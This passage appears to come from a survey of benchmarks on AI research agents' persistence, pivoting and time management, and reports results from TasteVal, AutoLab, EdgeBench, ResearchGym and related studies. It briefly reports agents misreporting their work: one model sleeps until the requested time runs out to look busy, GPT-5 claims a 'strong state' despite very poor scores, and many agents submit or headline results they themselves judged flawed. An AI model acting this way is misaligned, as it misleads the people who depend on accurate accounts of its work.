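Fable 5.1 also rarely abandoned an idea while an experiment was under way, and it cancelled experiments mainly because of bugs. In their best attempts, the experts cancelled 11% of the experiments they proposed. Opus 5.5 cancelled 7%, Fable 5.1 3%, and GPT-6 Astra less than 1%. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. If an agent bundles five versions of an idea and the first two fail, it can save the computing time for the other three only by stopping the experiment.

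A cancellation is not necessarily a pivot, because the Researcher might cancel an experiment to correct a mistake and then continue with the same idea. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how often anyone pivoted or whether pivoting helped. The best models beat the experts while cancelling far less often, so their low cancellation rates do not show that they persisted too long.

In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 in a scaffold called ReAct-Super-Think, which kept the model generating tokens while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 or the experiment had finished. In this scaffold, Opus 5.0 commonly made numerical predictions beforehand and listed criteria for stopping an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 in the ordinary scaffold. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high, at 53% greater total cost, but the 95% interval (0.86 to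 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, so any improvement might not have come from the stopping criteria.

### Can models predict which experiments will work?

Jaffe and Sherburn separately tested how well models make the forecasts that the switching rule needs, using 1,173 experiments from 120 runs. They showed a model each experiment's description, along with the run's earlier experiments and scores, and asked it to predict the validation score.

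Forecast errors were measured relative to the run's usual change in score between experiments. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, with an error of roughly 0.4.

Models can partly predict what an experiment will achieve, but their forecasts are far from the best possible. The test also covers only one experiment at a time, while a decision to pivot depends on what several more might achieve.

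### Does TasteVal measure research judgement or metric optimisation?

A Researcher can do well on TasteVal by steadily improving a metric, which is only part of what researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this objection themselves, saying that progress on their tasks has relied on "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning tuning settings and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. They warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires novel ideas.

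Their analysis of the submissions supports this. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Stronger models more often combined existing methods or changed part of one. The experts didn't introduce new components either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component. A 40-hour race for the best score may give both people and models little reason to try an unusual idea, in which case TasteVal is weak evidence of how well either would handle one.

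Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four of the tasks with the validation set, the scores and the scoring method hidden. They told the Researcher only that its submissions would receive a hidden score. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the comparison understates how the models would do against people under the same conditions.

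In almost all of these runs, the models built their own tests to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the true score poorly. The tasks still had a definite right answer in the hidden score, which open-ended projects often lack.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a model of how AI might speed up its own development, the probability that improving research judgement alone would produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as quickly as the ones it measures.

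*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to choosing problems. It compared models' judgments on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. However, the test measures agreement with expert opinion, and the experts could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

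## Benchmarks with a fixed time budget: stopping early and running out

Unlike TasteVal, most benchmarks with a time limit let the agent decide when to stop, so their records show how often agents stop too soon and how often they run out of time with nothing to submit. AutoLab, which Xu and colleagues released in June 2026, has many examples of both.

### AutoLab

Each of AutoLab's 36 tasks starts with working but deliberately weak code, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running machine-learning models, and four involve writing faster code for GPUs. The agent can run a test script as often as it likes, but its final score comes from hidden tests.

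Scores range from 0, for code no better than the original, to 1. On the speed tasks, the scale is logarithmic, and matching a human-written reference solution earns 0.5. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, which is 7.5 times as fast. To score 1, an agent would have to be 7.5 times as fast as the reference, taking about 13 milliseconds. On most of the other tasks, matching the reference earns 1.

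Xu and colleagues ran 17 models in the same scaffold, three times per task. Seven of them scored as follows:

| Model | Average score | Average of best score in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4-20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.27 | 0.39 |

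In its best run on the 750-millisecond program, Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes and measurements in about 40 minutes and got the time down to 18 milliseconds. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 stalled between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Grok-4-20 ran the test script once and soon stopped.

Xu and colleagues measured persistence by the average number of steps and hours in a model's runs, and models with more of either tended to score higher. Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that persistence in testing, editing and using the results predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt does, but they give no correlation coefficient for either, so it is unclear how much better.

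### Two ways to waste a budget

About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all 302 and found that models tended to misjudge their time in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 tended to submit early, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus often used the whole budget without submitting anything.

Some agents ran out of time after taking only a few actions. On a puzzle about a simulated processor, all three of Kimi K2.6's runs timed out after 2 to 11 steps because the model spent so long thinking about each one. DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 runs on the GPU tasks. These agents needed to test something sooner, which is a different problem from refining a failed approach for too long.

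Xu and colleagues' published categories do not show exactly how many runs failed because of early stopping. Their "capability gap" category includes both agents that gave up without improving the code and agents that submitted incorrect programs.

### Does persistence raise scores?

More capable models may both iterate more and score higher because they can think of more changes worth trying. If so, extra steps would be a sign of ability, and making a weaker model continue would not help it much.

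Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they reran four models on 25 of the tasks in a different scaffold. To prevent early submission, they instructed agents in the prompt to keep optimising until they had used a meaningful fraction of their budget or matched the reference. Compared with the standard scaffold, the average score rose by 0.20 for MiMo V2.5 and by 0.13 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Persistence probably helped these models, but the scaffold and the prompt changed together, so the gain could have come from either.

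GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.03, even though Xu and colleagues mainly blame early stopping for its low rank. It did better in a third, simpler scaffold, where it scored 0.50 and the other three models scored between 0.21 and 0.27. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 can often find in one pass the solutions that weaker models reach by trial and error. If so, more iteration would not have raised its score much. Results were also mixed in the PaperBench experiment, where removing the option to stop helped o1 and o3-mini but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

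Persistence did not always help Opus 4.6 either. It scored zero in all three runs of two tasks, one of which was to speed up a program that serves a language model to many users. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 scored between 0.31 and 0.53 on both.

### How scores grow over longer runs

Varying the time limit for the same model gives better evidence than comparing models that persist with models that stop early. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to ten hours and one H100 chip to raise a base model's score on a chosen test, such as mathematics or coding. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. With a one-hour limit, the agents' models averaged 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

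The best agent in the original study, running on Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the instruction-following versions released by the base models' developers. By November 2026, Opus 4.8 had reached 32.9% under the same ten-hour limit, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

Most of the agents in the original study stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped before ten hours. Among agents in the same scaffold, those that ran longer scored higher, and the researchers suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could raise scores.

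Two models worked longer at high reasoning effort than at medium, but only one of them scored higher. GPT-5.3 Codex worked for 99 minutes instead of 53, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked for about five and a half hours instead of four, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues think the extra reasoning filled GPT-5.1 Codex Max's context more often, forcing it to replace its history with summaries.

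*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, follows agents for at least 12 hours on 134 tasks in areas including science, software and mathematics. Its scaffold resumes agents that stop or crash, so it shows what agents achieve when something keeps them going. The scores are the best that each agent had reached by a given time, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
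|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 earned about three-quarters of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. The ByteDance team found that these averages closely follow a curve called a log-sigmoid:

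S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after time *t*, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. If β were 1, an agent would reach 50% of the ceiling at t_mid, 67% after twice as long and 80% after four times as long. The same kind of curve fitted smaller sets of runs lasting 28 and 72 hours. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the pattern of slowing gains.

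The curve is an average over many tasks. Single runs often had long plateaus followed by sudden jumps, so an agent that has not improved for two hours cannot use the curve to tell whether it is stuck.

The long runs did benefit from what the agent had already learned. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 scored 43.0. The best of six separate two-hour runs, which carried nothing over and so offered only extra chances to get lucky, scored 36.1. But the restarts between the short runs came at fixed times and threw away all the work, so the result does not show whether a stuck agent should start over with its notes.

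The team also tested two ways of keeping agents going on 14 tasks. Codex's goal mode keeps the agent working towards a stated goal, and the Ralph loop gives the agent its instructions again whenever it stops. GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 without either, 43.1 with goal mode and 43.4 with the loop. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.4 were 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6. More than four-fifths of GPT-5.4's gain from goal mode came from two tasks, so it might not appear on a different set of tasks.

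### Why agents misjudge time

Agents can also waste a budget by misjudging how much of it they have used. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 built software to analyse videos of fruit flies. Researchers had activated nerve cells in the flies with light. The work had seven stages, including tracking the flies, locating their legs and wings, and testing whether their walking had changed.

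In four cases, an agent stopped a training run after overestimating its running time by a factor of 13 to 42, because it mistook total processor time for clock time. Processor time is summed across all cores, so a program that keeps 20 cores busy for 15 minutes uses five hours of processor time. An agent with a six-hour limit, as in this study, might then stop a healthy run because it believes its time is nearly up.

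Another agent stopped a training run after only three passes through the data, saying that the run had "plateaued". The agent then switched to a method that did worse at first, but let that one continue. It seems to have abandoned the first method too early, and it did not hold the two methods to the same standard.

Agents make such mistakes partly because a language model has no internal clock. It has to infer the time from its context, such as timestamps, logs and the output of a clock command. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how much agents depend on these clues by asking them how long a finished run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 with the clues and 5.4 without them. Without the clues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the error for the two GPT models came from short questions, and estimates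 for longer tasks were better. An agent that relies on a number in a log can be badly wrong if it misunderstands what that number measures.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. For each task, the longest period was typically 16 times the shortest. In a separate test, agents predicted how long each task would take them if no period was set.

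| Model | Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | Typical error in predicting its own working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 2.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed. The requested time had more effect on open-ended tasks, including some from PaperBench and PostTrainBench, where the trend implies that asking for 16 times as long would produce about 8.5 times as much work.

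All three models usually overestimated how long they would need, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. An agent that overestimates could reject an approach as too slow even though there is time to try it.

Time spent on a run is also a poor measure of effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 of Astra's runs that had ended on time, excluding simple question-answering. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 24, it spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. Asking for the longest run time raised each model's score on only about a quarter of tasks, though many of the tasks were short questions with little room for improvement.

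### Showing agents their remaining budget

With a timer, an agent does not have to guess how much time is left, but it still has to plan its work to fit. Opus 4.5 regularly checked the time left in PostTrainBench, yet in one run it started a training job that would have taken almost 15 hours when it had less than ten left. The job timed out at 38% complete after nearly six hours, more than half of the agent's budget. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the training data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and finished a new run. It eventually raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37.3%.

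*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a more active reminder called Budget Tracker. Before each step, it shows the agent how many times it has used each tool and how many uses remain. At the start, it also gives advice on how to use the tools when the budget is large or small. The paper concludes that awareness of the budget helps agents make good use of more resources. This budget counts tool uses, but an agent doing machine-learning research would also need to see how many hours it has left.

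*BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can forecast their token use. It shows an agent its limit and the tokens it has used at each step, then asks it to give a range for the tokens it still needs or answer "impossible". A plan no longer fitting the budget is one of the clearest reasons to switch to a plan that needs fewer tokens.

### Persistence in testing and persistence with one idea

AutoLab's results favour agents that keep going, but this does not mean fixation is harmless, because a count of steps or hours does not show what the agent kept doing. An agent that tests ten methods and an agent that adjusts one method ten times can look equally persistent. When Xu and colleagues wrote a prompt to discourage early submission, they also instructed the agent to undo any change that made the result worse and try something else.

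In PostTrainBench, agents often revised their training scripts without changing their basic method. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Some wrote up to ten versions of their script, changing the data, settings or format each time. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and they always did so after fine-tuning.

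Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official models will probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model's outputs, or a new method. This doesn't prove that the agents should have switched to one of these within ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in 33% of tasks and scored 16.4%, while Opus 4.6 used it in 3% and scored 23.2%. Because Opus 4.6 is the more capable model, this comparison can't show which method was better.

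In one EdgeBench run, GPT-5.5 tested persistently but also changed its focus. It had 12 hours to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and it submitted 224 versions, only 27 of which improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. After its progress on cleaning up the signal levelled off, the separate scores for each part of the task showed that its estimates of the black holes' motion were the biggest weakness. It turned to those estimates, and its total score rose from 52.3 to 59.7 within about an hour. The agent kept most of its existing analysis, so it changed targets within one approach rather than fully pivoting.

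GPT-5.5 could redirect its effort because it could see from its scores where it was failing. In the neuroscience study, Horstmann and colleagues found that agents with a clear measure of success made good use of repeated attempts. When agents had to locate parts of a fly's body and could check their answers against labelled examples, every run that produced more than one version improved from the first version to the last. Nine of the 11 agents submitted their best version.

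The agents had no such measure when they tracked whole flies through a video. Six of eight submitted a version worse than one they had made earlier, and four submitted one worse than their first attempt. They often looked at images of their results but misread them or dismissed the errors. Telling them to keep their best version would not have been enough, because they could not identify it.

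## Reading agents' logs on day-long research tasks

Someone has to read an agent's log to tell whether it tested ten ideas or adjusted one idea ten times. Garikaparthi and colleagues read the logs of more than 35 runs on ResearchGym, the benchmark they released in February 2026. They also changed the conditions of some runs to find out whether the agents lacked time, ideas or a good scaffold.

### ResearchGym's tasks and main result

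ResearchGym uses five papers that leading machine-learning conferences recognized in 2025, for example with an award or a talk. For each paper, Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the datasets, the scoring code and the older methods the paper tried to beat, but removed the paper's own method. The agent has to devise a new method that beats the strongest older one, which serves as the baseline.

The five problems are:

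- teaching an image classifier new classes without it forgetting the old ones (continual learning)
- splitting materials-science text into tokens without breaking up chemical names
- matching images with text when the queries differ from the training data
- explaining which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction
- choosing which past experiences a reinforcement-learning agent should learn from again (experience replay)

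Together they contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat a problem on another dataset. Each problem has a primary sub-task that agents should do first.

GPT-5 made three runs on each problem, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. Its instructions were to keep improving its solution until the time ran out. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked pages connected to the five papers.

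Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline, and GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. These are the scores on the primary sub-tasks, as a percentage of the published method's score:

| Problem | Baseline | GPT-5, average of three runs | GPT-5, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 99% | 40% | 94% |
| Materials text | 99% | 17% | 49% |
| Image–text matching | 98% | 63% | 96% |
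| Time series | 96% | 64% | 107% |
| Experience replay | 83% | 14% | 34% |

Most baselines were already close to the published methods, so a run could reach 94% of the published score and still do worse than its starting code. Results also varied widely between runs. On continual learning, the three runs reached 93%, 21% and 4% of a baseline's accuracy.

Progress levelled off after about nine hours, which Garikaparthi and colleagues link to the agent losing track of its work as its context filled up. Their curve is weak evidence that agents generally stop improving at nine hours, because it follows the best of three runs on only five problems, so a single breakthrough can move it a lot. The winning run also got its top score after 9 hours and 21 minutes, and all runs had to end by 12 hours.

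### Extra time, the missing idea and other scaffolds

Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each problem with another 12 hours and $10. Most of these runs still plateaued, and much of the extra time went on retries. Money had not been the main constraint on some of the original runs, since the three on continual learning had cost between $1.14 and $2.63.

A resumed run keeps its approach and its code, so this test mostly shows that more time did not fix approaches the agent had already settled on. A new attempt might have been a better use of the 12 hours, given how much separate runs varied.

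In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5 a short description of the published method's main idea, without code or settings. If the agent had mainly lacked a good idea, this hint should have helped a lot. They also tried a version of the scaffold that let GPT-5 run several jobs in parallel, and two commercial scaffolds with newer models (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex), which had 24 hours and $20.

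Each condition except ordinary GPT-5 had one run per problem. Scores are again percentages of the published method's score. A dash means the agent produced no valid result, which counts as zero in the average.

| Condition | Continual learning | Materials text | Image–text matching | Time series | Experience replay | Average | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary runs | 40% | 17% | 63% | 64% | 14% | 39% | 26.5% |
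| GPT-5 with the hint | 89% | 83% | 93% | – | 2% | 53% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 with parallel jobs | 66% | – | – | – | 0% | 13% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 99% | – | – | – | 22% | 24% | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 98% | 49% | 97% | 17% | 50% | 62% | 62.6% |

None of the runs in which GPT-5 received a hint beat the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas held GPT-5 back more than finding them did. In the experience replay task, for example, the hint described a model that generates artificial experiences to learn from. GPT-5 understood the design, but its generator never produced any data.

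The hint did seem to help, though. With it, the average score rose from 39% to 53% and the share of sub-tasks completed roughly doubled. The time-series run also produced a full set of results, but the grading script rejected them because the files were in the wrong folders. Those results reached about 77% of the published score, and counting them would raise the hinted average to about 69%. With one run per problem, luck could account for much of the improvement.

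On four of the five problems, the hinted runs also used up their $10 within about three to five hours of their 12-hour limit, spending much of it on debugging. The test therefore shows that GPT-5 could not get these methods working well for $10. It might have managed with more money, but the researchers did not combine the hint with a larger budget.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found similar bottlenecks in the commercial scaffolds, although GPT-5.2-Codex was better at debugging and scored higher overall. The model, scaffold and budget changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Both newer models came close to the baseline on continual learning, where GPT-5 had averaged only 40%. Claude Code's result on image–text matching did not count because the agent had combined scores from two incompatible configurations.

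A scaffold designed for research might help more than these general coding tools did. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that tailoring a scaffold to research can help agents escape local optima (solutions that no small change will improve). Its scaffold includes instructions to save every verified improvement, undo failed experiments and restore the best version before finishing, so an agent risks less by trying something different.

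### One method under many names

Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the ideas behind the agents' methods and found that, for each problem, most were variations on one theme. In continual learning, they checked more than 20 runs, and every one combined LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier classes. The agents gave these methods names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA.

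On the time-series problem, four of the five methods were variants of a technique called integrated gradients. On experience replay, four of the five prioritized experiences at "critical decision boundaries".

Some of this similarity came from agents following instructions. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider it striking because, they say, the task descriptions left the approach open, but the descriptions contained some strong cues. The continual learning description advised using LoRA or techniques inspired by it, and the starting code included LoRA. The experience replay description mentioned critical decision boundaries as an example of where useful experiences occur. The agents did choose the penalty in continual learning themselves.

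The published methods also belonged to the same broad families. The continual learning method is a form of LoRA, and the time series method is a form of integrated gradients. An agent could have found either without leaving its family of methods, so the similarity of the agents' ideas does not by itself show that they should have pivoted. Larger studies of idea diversity, covered later, test whether searching more widely improves results.

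The agents' responses to bad results are better evidence of fixation. On continual learning, early versions of GPT-5's method had accuracies of 20–30%, while the baselines had 80–90%. GPT-5 acknowledged the poor performance but responded by tuning settings and trying small variations. On other problems, agents also blamed poor results on their settings or too little training, and did not question the approach.

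Yet one of these continual-learning runs succeeded by persisting. Its accuracy stayed below 12% of the baseline's for five hours, then rose to 93% in the sixth, after the agent fixed a numerical fault in how it merged the LoRA updates. If the agent had pivoted at hour five, it would have abandoned a workable method because of a bug. The other two runs never recovered, and their low scores are not enough to tell whether they needed a new idea or a similar fix.

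The materials runs contain both kinds of error. One agent came within about three points of the baseline on one dataset after 80 minutes, then moved on to other sub-tasks and never came back to it, though it had budget left. Another agent tried 26 times to get a result on a second dataset and failed every time.

### A frozen log and three empty ones

In one continual-learning run, Opus 4.5 started a training job in Claude Code that crashed, and the run lost more than eight hours. The job's log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13, saw the same size and timestamp each time, and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. But the job was using more memory than before, so the agent decided that training was continuing and that the computer was buffering the output.

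GPT-5 made the opposite mistake when it could run jobs in parallel. On the experience replay task, it started three training jobs, saw nothing in their logs, assumed they had failed, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The researchers later found that the jobs were writing results to one folder while the grading script read from another. They could not tell whether the jobs had been stuck or writing their logs somewhere unexpected. GPT-5 never found the folder mismatch, and the run scored zero.

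Both agents reached conclusions about their jobs without checking whether the jobs were making progress. Telling Opus 4.5 to give up sooner might have saved its run, but the same advice could have made GPT-5 cancel its jobs even earlier. Both needed a better test, such as whether a job had saved any new results.

Agents also expressed confidence that their results did not support. In the hinted run on experience replay, GPT-5 said its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. It made such statements after changing code or launching a job, before seeing any evidence of improvement.

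### The run that beat a published method

The one successful run was on the time-series problem, where GPT-5 used integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by tracking how the model's output changes as each input moves from a neutral value to its real one. GPT-5 applied the method to the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, instead of to the predicted class alone. It also averaged the results over slightly noisy copies of the data, smoothed them over time and discarded negative contributions.

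The grader replaces the inputs that the explanation marks as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. With average values as the replacement, GPT-5's method scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the baseline. With zeros, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Its lead over the baseline averaged 11.5% across the two measures, so it won on the benchmark's combined measure.

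Garikaparthi and colleagues credit the run's success to experimental discipline, including 13 rounds of evaluation and targeted changes. The scores along the way looked much less promising:

| Time into the run | Score with average values | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 57 min | 0.231 | 0.333 |
| 5 h 55 min | 0.103 | 0.590 |
| 7 h 32 min | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 8 h 10 min | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| 9 h 21 min | 0.589 | 0.525 |

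Someone reading this log eight hours into the run would have seen the agent adjust one family of methods for three hours while its scores fell, and could easily have concluded that it was fixated. Once a reader knows how a run ended, the same behaviour looks like discipline or stubbornness depending on the outcome, and the researchers knew the outcome when they explained this agent's behaviour.

### What the failure categories can show

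Garikaparthi and colleagues sorted the recurring problems in the logs into seven categories:

| Category | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence in weak hypotheses | Committed to a method without basic checks, such as reproducing the baseline |
| Optimization and myopia | Tuned settings when the results called for a bigger change |
| Non-comparable experiments | Changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation, so they could not tell what had helped |
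| Impatience and premature convergence | Kept patching the first approach that ran instead of trying others |
| Poor time and resource management | Started expensive jobs before checking the code, or left too little time for grading |
| Parallel experiment collapse | Lost track of what they had tried, what had failed and what was still open |
| Context-length limits | Made more errors as the context filled, and lost important information in summaries |

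The categories "Optimization and myopia" and "Impatience and premature convergence" both describe fixation, despite the word "impatience". No category specifically covers premature abandonment, although the cancelled jobs and the neglected materials result are plausible examples of it. A reader who applied these categories to new logs might therefore overlook premature abandonment.

The paper does not count how often each behaviour occurred or report whether independent readers would sort the logs the same way. The logs show that these behaviours happen, but five problems and mostly one model are too small a sample to estimate how common they are in AI research generally.

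There are also no logs of people working under the same limits. The published methods show what human researchers achieved, but they did not have to finish within 12 hours. An expert starting from the same code might also have spent five hours on a bug or failed to beat a strong baseline. Without such logs, it is hard to tell which behaviours are specific to agents and which result from doing difficult research on a short deadline.

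### Counting failures in 800 newer runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tried to measure how often such failures occur. It collected 800 runs by having eight models each attempt 100 tasks once. The tasks were based on published research in seven scientific fields, and the models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Experts read complete trajectories and developed a list of 45 failure patterns. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then inspected the logs, code and data from every run and labeled the failures using this list.

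Three of the patterns are failures to change plan: tuning minor settings instead of searching more widely, giving up at the first difficulty, and persisting on a dead-end path. Together they account for about 3% of all labels. A separate pattern, getting stuck within a narrow set of hypotheses, appeared in roughly a quarter of runs, judging from the published percentages.

In a different and much more common failure, seen in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then submitted the work without fixing it. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the headline result "uninterpretable", but it still opened its abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Helping agents like this notice more problems may do little unless they also act on what they find.

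These percentages are less precise than they look. The labelling agent had instructions to cover 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, which could push it to find faults even in fairly good work. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues did not report agreement for each pattern, and they have less confidence in the group that includes failures to change plan. They also did not compare failures with the remaining budget, so they cannot rule out that some agents stopped or searched narrowly because they were running out of time or tokens.

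The researchers' failure categories can also hide premature abandonment. In one run, GLM-5.2 tried to restore damaged images with strong existing models, but the programs hung. The agent attributed this to the graphics chip and switched to a weaker model. The real cause was leftover processes from jobs it had killed, as it had recognised at one point in the log. Fei and colleagues classify this as an engineering error, so it does not count as a failure to change plan, even though the misdiagnosis led the agent to abandon a better approach.

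Fei and colleagues say the agent in another run misallocated its effort. It had to solve six physics problems and was scored on the average. The agent recognised that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was dragging down the average but, after more work on it, decided that the data limited further progress. It then raised another problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have added about as much. Moving on was still reasonable if the agent was right about the data.

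Fei and colleagues attribute the recurring failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight used Claude Code. Separating the two causes would require running the same model in several scaffolds.

Some forms of repetition depend on the model. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found that its models, before training, mostly failed by repeating ineffective edits until they reached their limits. After training on automatically generated research tasks, they escaped these loops and tried other strategies. Frontier models avoided the loops without this training but often still scored below the baseline, so avoiding repetition doesn't ensure that an agent finds a better approach.

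### Does the hint result clear poor pivoting?

The hint result weakens the claim that poor pivoting was the main reason GPT-5 failed on ResearchGym. GPT-5 started with an idea known to succeed and still fell short of the baseline, so even a perfectly timed pivot to that idea would probably have fallen short too.

But the hint only told the agent where to start. The agent still had to decide when to stop, simplify or change course, and it did this badly on experience replay. GPT-5 kept working on a generator that produced no data and finished with 2% of the published score, while its ordinary runs averaged 14% with simpler methods. It probably should have abandoned the published idea. A hinted run can therefore fail because of both poor execution and fixation.

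The explanation also differs between problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was the stronger bottleneck overall, but in their detailed analysis of continual learning they identify ideas as the main one. None of the ordinary runs on that problem found the published method's key step, separating the size of each update from its direction. Yet the hinted run, which used that step, scored slightly lower than the best ordinary run.

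Poor execution also makes it harder to know when to pivot. If an agent's code often contains bugs, a failed experiment is only weak evidence against the idea it was testing. As in the worked example on switching, an agent with weak tests may have good reason to persist through more failures, but it would do better to make its tests more reliable first. One way is to reproduce the baseline, which checks that the data and scoring code work before the agent judges a new idea.

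ResearchGym did not include a more direct test, which would move some stuck runs to a different approach and let the others continue. Its results also come mostly from GPT-5, and later models are better at engineering. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents in their 2026 case studies could debug code and manage graphics chips without help, yet still struggled to find new approaches after their first hypotheses failed. Weak execution therefore explains those newer agents' failures less convincingly than it explains GPT-5's.

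## Case studies of open-ended projects lasting several days

ResearchGym's agents had a score to raise and a baseline to beat. Many research projects have neither, so the researcher has to decide what result would answer the question and whether a failed experiment is evidence against the idea or only shows a problem with the experiment. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies from the CRUX project in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on open-ended questions of this kind for six days. Expert reviewers firmly rejected both of the resulting papers.

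### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent tries to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the paper's findings because they are not yet online. The authors have spent months on the question, so they know it better than an ordinary reviewer would.

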